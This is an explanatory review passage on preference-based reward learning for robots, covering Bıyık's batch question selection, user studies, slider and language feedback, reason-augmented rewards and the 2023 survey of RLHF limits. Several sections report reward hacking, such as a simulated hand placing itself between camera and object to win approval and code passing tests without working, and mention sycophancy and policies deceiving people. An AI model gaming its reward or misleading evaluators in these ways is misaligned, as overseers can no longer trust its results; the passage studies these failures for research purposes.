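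Bıyık and Sadigh assume that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. They also ignore errors from using a finite list of questions, a finite sample of weights, an imperfect search and a simplified formula for human mistakes. In their proof, they count only the best question in each batch and assume that the other nine remove nothing. The proof therefore applies equally to a varied batch and to ten near-copies, so it covers greedy selection, the worst method in the simulations. It does not cover the medoid methods, because they can discard the best question.

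The 2019 paper extended the theorem to the DPP method, which also keeps the best question. But removing a large volume does not guarantee learning, as the identical trajectories in the previous section showed. The 2024 paper switched to information gain and has no corresponding theorem, so the case for the DPP method depends on the simulations.

### Ten people, two tasks

The only user study in this work dates from the 2018 paper, and the 2024 paper reports it again. Ten people aged 18 to 53 each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing, in batches of ten. For driving, they were told to aim for safety and efficiency, and for tossing, they could choose either of two baskets as the target.

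Bıyık and Sadigh report that about 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving when they fixed the car's speed and let the system choose only the steering. Tossing looked reasonable after about 100 answers. They judged both by looking at the behaviour, without a numerical threshold or ratings from the participants.

Eight participants had similar driving preferences. Of the other two, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other saw some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The robot was also less certain about these two people's weights. Preferences for tossing varied more, and the paper sorts participants into four groups:

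- people who wanted the far, green basket but preferred the near, red one to missing both
- three people who wanted the red basket
- people who wanted the green basket so much that they preferred a long miss to the red basket, because it was at least an attempt at the green one
- people who wanted the green basket but were unsure how to compare throws that landed between the two, which left the robot less certain of their weights

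These differences limit when batches can be used to question several people in parallel. Biyik and colleagues recommend this for people with the same or similar preferences, and no single reward would suit both the green-basket and the red-basket users.

The study shows that answers given in batches can teach a robot recognizably different goals, but not that batches work better than other ways of choosing questions. Every participant answered questions chosen by successive elimination with volume removal, so the study tested neither the DPP nor information gain. Seventy answers is also a lot to ask of someone at home when the robot has only four weights to learn.

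All the evidence for the DPP method on robot tasks therefore comes from simulated users whose rewards had exactly the form the method assumes, a weighted sum of three to six handwritten features. These features matter even more here than in one-at-a-time selection, because the method also uses them to measure how similar questions are. If the designer leaves out a feature that people care about, such as how smoothly a car brakes, the method treats two questions that differ only in braking as identical and avoids putting both in the same batch. Bıyık and colleagues plan to learn the features along with the preferences.

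## The limits of RLHF in the 2023 survey and in Bıyık's own research

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys what can go wrong with RLHF, mainly in language models. Stephen Casper and Xander Davies were the central writers and organizers. Bıyık is one of 32 authors, and the paper lists him as one of five advisers, along with Sadigh and Dragan. Readers can't tell which passages, if any, came from him, so the claims are the group's. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and LIRA Lab's *Publications* page lists it as an outstanding paper finalist.

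Casper and colleagues sort the problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, or the policy, which is the system that RLHF trains to act. They call a problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF.

| Source of the problem | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
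|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | People can be misled into approving bad outputs |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | One reward function can't represent a diverse society |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | A policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 | – |

Developers can ease a fundamental problem, but they can't solve it with RLHF alone. (Two sentences in the paper omit a "not" and state the opposite, but the discussion section gives the intended meaning.) Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary of this category isn't sharp. They call several of their labels marginal, and they describe disagreement between people as a limit of AI alignment in general rather than of RLHF. The label "fundamental" is therefore closer to a prediction that a problem will persist than to a proof that it can't be solved.

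The survey lists most of the reward model's problems as fundamental. Bıyık works on reward models, and his research bears most directly on three of the survey's limits.

### How strongly people prefer

A comparison shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much. In the survey's example, actions of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. The evaluator sees that type B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its value in the other 60% and judges it worth 0. If the evaluator always picks the action that looks better, A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though the average judged value of B is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times that of A.

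A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices would give A a reward higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap would be the same if the good cases of B were worth 1,000. Collecting more comparisons would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong ranking.

The example depends on an evaluator who never makes mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of their choices carries some information about how strong their preferences are, but only because of those mistakes. An evaluator who followed that model would pick A 73% of the time when B looked worthless and almost never when B looked worth 10. A would then win only 44% of all comparisons, and B would correctly come out ahead. But if all the values were three times as large, the evaluator would make fewer mistakes, and A would win 57%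 of comparisons and wrongly come out ahead.

A more direct solution is to ask. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, gave people a slider that runs from a strong preference for one trajectory to a strong preference for the other. They assume that, apart from random noise, its position is proportional to the difference in reward:

position = (R(A) − R(B)) / g,

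where g is the difference at which the person pushes the slider all the way to the end. In the survey's example with g = 10, the person would move the slider 0.1 towards A in 60% of cases and 0.9 towards B in the rest. The average is 0.3 towards B, which corresponds to a reward difference of 3, exactly the gap between the averages of 4 and 1. With g = 1, however, every answer would be at one end or the other, and the average would be 0.2 towards A. The robot therefore has to learn how each person uses the slider as well as what they want. Casper and colleagues discuss this method and raise the same difficulty.

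In a simulated driving task with ten features, 20 slider answers gave a match of 0.86 between the learned and true weights, where 1 is perfect. The same number of choices, with "about equal" allowed, gave 0.77. Wilde and colleagues also ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a Fetch robot served a drink. Ten slider answers predicted a person's answers to new questions significantly better than ten choices did. But participants did not rate the resulting behaviour significantly differently, and they found the slider slightly harder to use. The first study also compared questions chosen by information gain with random questions, which the 2019 user studies had not done. With slider answers, the questions chosen by information gain led to significantly better predictions.

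Language can carry even more information. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, showed people one trajectory at a time and let them type a correction such as "move farther from the stove". Their method represents trajectories and sentences as vectors in the same space. It adds the sentence's vector to the trajectory's to represent an imaginary improved trajectory, then trains the reward model to score it above the original. It also trains the model to score the requested change above others the person could have asked for.

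Ten people taught a real robot arm to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. In a survey about their experience, they scored the language method 23.9% higher on average than comparisons. They also took 11.3% less time to answer each question with the language method, including typing, so most of the nearly twofold speed-up that Bıyık reports would have to come from needing fewer answers. In a follow-up, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) used information gain to choose which trajectory to show, which raised users' scores by another 8.31% over random choice.

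These results count against Casper and colleagues' claim in the survey that the tradeoff between rich and efficient feedback is unavoidable because richer answers take more effort. Sliders fit that description, but typed corrections were both richer and quicker. Effort involves more than time, however, and eight of the ten participants found comparisons convenient, while six said the same of language. Yang and colleagues also needed 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences to prepare the system for use. Language also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because "Move farther from the stove" shows what the person cares about but not how much speed they would give up for it.

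### When people disagree

RLHF for language models usually trains one reward model on answers from many people. Casper and colleagues cite three language-model projects in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. They argue that fitting one reward to such data treats disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail and the reward model may not reflect those of minority groups.

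Agreement rates alone can't show how much people differ in what they want. Suppose two annotators have identical preferences but each independently picks the wrong option 18% of the time. They will agree 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, of the time, the middle of the reported range. The survey's other evidence is Bıyık's own 2018 user study, which it cites to show that preferences form distinct clusters. That study is better suited to the question because the robot learned a separate reward for each person, but it had only ten participants.

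A natural response is to learn several rewards and how common each one is. The survey cites a 2016 proof that pooled comparisons aren't enough for this. Suppose half of all users rank three throws X, Y, Z from best to worst and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. The same would happen if half ranked them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y, even though the obvious compromise is Y in the first population and X in the second. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations.

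*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), by Vivek Myers, Bıyık and two colleagues, takes this approach, using rankings to learn a reward with several distinct components. LIRA Lab also lists a 2024 paper on predicting the toxicity of text when annotators disagree, and a 2025 workshop paper on estimating annotators' expertise. Expertise is a different source of disagreement, because two people can want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. A system that measures expertise by agreement with the majority will treat people with unusual tastes as incompetent.

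None of this settles what a shared system should do once it knows that its users want incompatible things. Casper and colleagues compare the problem to democracy, which also doesn't satisfy everyone, though people tend to find it more acceptable than the alternatives. They suggest judging RLHF the same way, by whether its method of combining preferences is acceptable. The question doesn't arise for a household robot with one user, since it can simply learn that person's reward, but it does arise when a family shares the robot.

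Zhou and Bıyık regard disagreement among respondents as a critical problem, but one largely separate from learning with fewer answers. It is reasonable to study the two separately, but both problems arose in their own tests with crowdworkers, where they attributed the poor predictions to disagreement. If the answers come from people with different rewards, choosing better questions for a single reward model can't remove the conflict.

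### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward model can mistake the cause of a person's preferences even when every answer is correct. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a large box. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. The person always chooses the large box, but these choices fit a preference for red equally well.

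Suppose a reward function can give up to 2 points for size, for redness or for a mixture of both. The table shows the probability of choosing the large box under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Points for size and redness | Large red or small blue | Large blue or small red |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Comparisons of the first kind cannot distinguish these rewards, no matter how many are made. One solution, from Bıyık's earlier work, is to choose comparisons by information gain. If the robot considers the first two rewards equally likely, the comparison in the middle column provides no information and the one on the right provides 0.47 bits, so the robot would choose the one on the right. But this only works if the robot already represents size and colour separately and can produce a large blue box. A neural network trained on a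 fixed set of recordings may not be able to do either.

The mistake becomes more serious when a policy optimizes the learned reward. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what people wanted. In one of the survey's examples, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it. In another, language models trained without a penalty for drifting from their original behaviour often ended up producing nonsense. Unlike the language models, the hand exploited what people couldn't see, so a reward model that perfectly predicted their approval would have had the same flaw. Casper and colleagues also cite a proof that reward hacking is the default outcome under mild conditions, and experiments in which more capable agents were more prone to it.

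Hwang and colleagues address the first part of the problem by asking people for a reason along with each choice. Their method represents the trajectory, the task and the reason as vectors v, t and u. The reward is v · t, and the method splits v into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

v_reason = (v · u / u · u) u,  v_rest = v − v_reason.

Training then pushes the first part to explain the person's choice by itself. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the remainder to give both trajectories the same reward. A third term keeps the first part from making up the whole reward, because the remainder may still contain useful information about the task.

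In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and blue in the other training task, and the reason given was always that "the cube is larger". Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model still preferred the right trajectory in the picking task, first with the simulator's numerical state as input and then with images.

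| Training method | Numerical state | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Comparisons, two tasks | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Reasons used to split the reward | 0.82 | 0.71 |

With the original colours, every method was right at least 83% of the time, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. A score of 0.17 means the model preferred the wrong cube about five times out of six, which is much worse than guessing. Doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised the new method's score on numerical states from 0.82 to 0.91 but barely helped the other methods. This supports the survey's claim that correct labels are not enough. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the new method still scored 0.78. It did not help everywhere. With four training tasks, it scored 0.86 on pulling, while using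 reasons as an extra training signal scored 0.91.

The opposite colours in the two tasks probably matter a great deal, because the method isn't told what "larger" looks like and has to learn it from the trajectories. If the larger cube had been red in both tasks, "larger" could equally well have meant red. An ordinary reward model can learn "red" for one task and "blue" for the other, but giving the same reason for both tasks pushes the model to find what they have in common.

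A program also generated all the choices and reasons, and the reasons were always true. Real people may leave out what matters or not know why they prefer something. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and that they tested only in simulation. Policies trained on the new rewards did better after the colour swap, but they learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which gave them little chance to find new ways to exploit the reward model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the method helps a reward model learn the right cause than that it prevents reward hacking.

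### Safeguards and disclosure

Casper and colleagues recommend keeping RLHF but combining it with other safeguards that fail in different ways, such as training against hostile inputs, outside audits and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they all missed the same failures. Casper and colleagues concede that independence may be hard to achieve, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other machine-learning methods.

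As the other half of the remedy, the survey recommends that companies using RLHF in high-stakes systems tell the public or auditors how they chose their annotators, what kind of feedback they collected and whether they modelled disagreement as noise. It also recommends disclosing the results of adversarial tests of the reward model and policy, including whether the policy can deceive people, and plans to monitor the system after release. Companies could share sensitive details only with auditors. These recommendations suit the three limits well, because an outsider who sees only the finished system can't tell whether its reward model ignored a minority or learned the wrong cause.

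### AI feedback and automatic checks

Later results support the survey's warning that reward models can learn the wrong causes of human preferences. In a second image test by Hwang and colleagues, preferred and rejected trajectories had different background colours. When the colours were swapped, the accuracy of ordinary reward models fell to 0.23 on one task and 0.11 on another. *Random Is Hard to Beat* supports the survey's warning that active learning is unreliable, at least for the language models it tested. Casper and colleagues were more cautious about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. They wrote that RLHF can make it worse, but that it also occurs before RLHF and that its causes were unclear.

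Some of the limits depend on who or what provides the feedback. An AI system can compare outputs, score them and give reasons at far lower cost than a person, so developers have less need to choose between detailed feedback and cheap feedback. It might also catch errors that people miss. In one study cited in the survey, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries. But humans and AI evaluators disagreed in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases in three experiments, and developers still need some way to know that the evaluator is aligned. People also still disagree with each other, but developers settle those disagreements less visibly when they choose the evaluator's training data and instructions.

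If a program can verify the answer to a maths problem or run tests on code, training on that task needs neither human judgements nor a learned reward model, so hidden preference strength, disagreement and misled evaluators stop being problems. Reward hacking is still possible when the check is a proxy, since code can pass its tests without working correctly. According to the survey, a policy can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards if that goal coincided with the right one during training.

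Such checks cover only part of a household robot's work. A sensor can confirm that the spoon has left its hook, but not that the robot moved in a way its user likes. *Robometer* (2026), which Bıyık co-wrote, instead uses trajectory comparisons to train a general-purpose reward model for robots. Reusing one model across many tasks could greatly reduce the feedback users need to give, but the model's mistakes could affect every robot trained with it.
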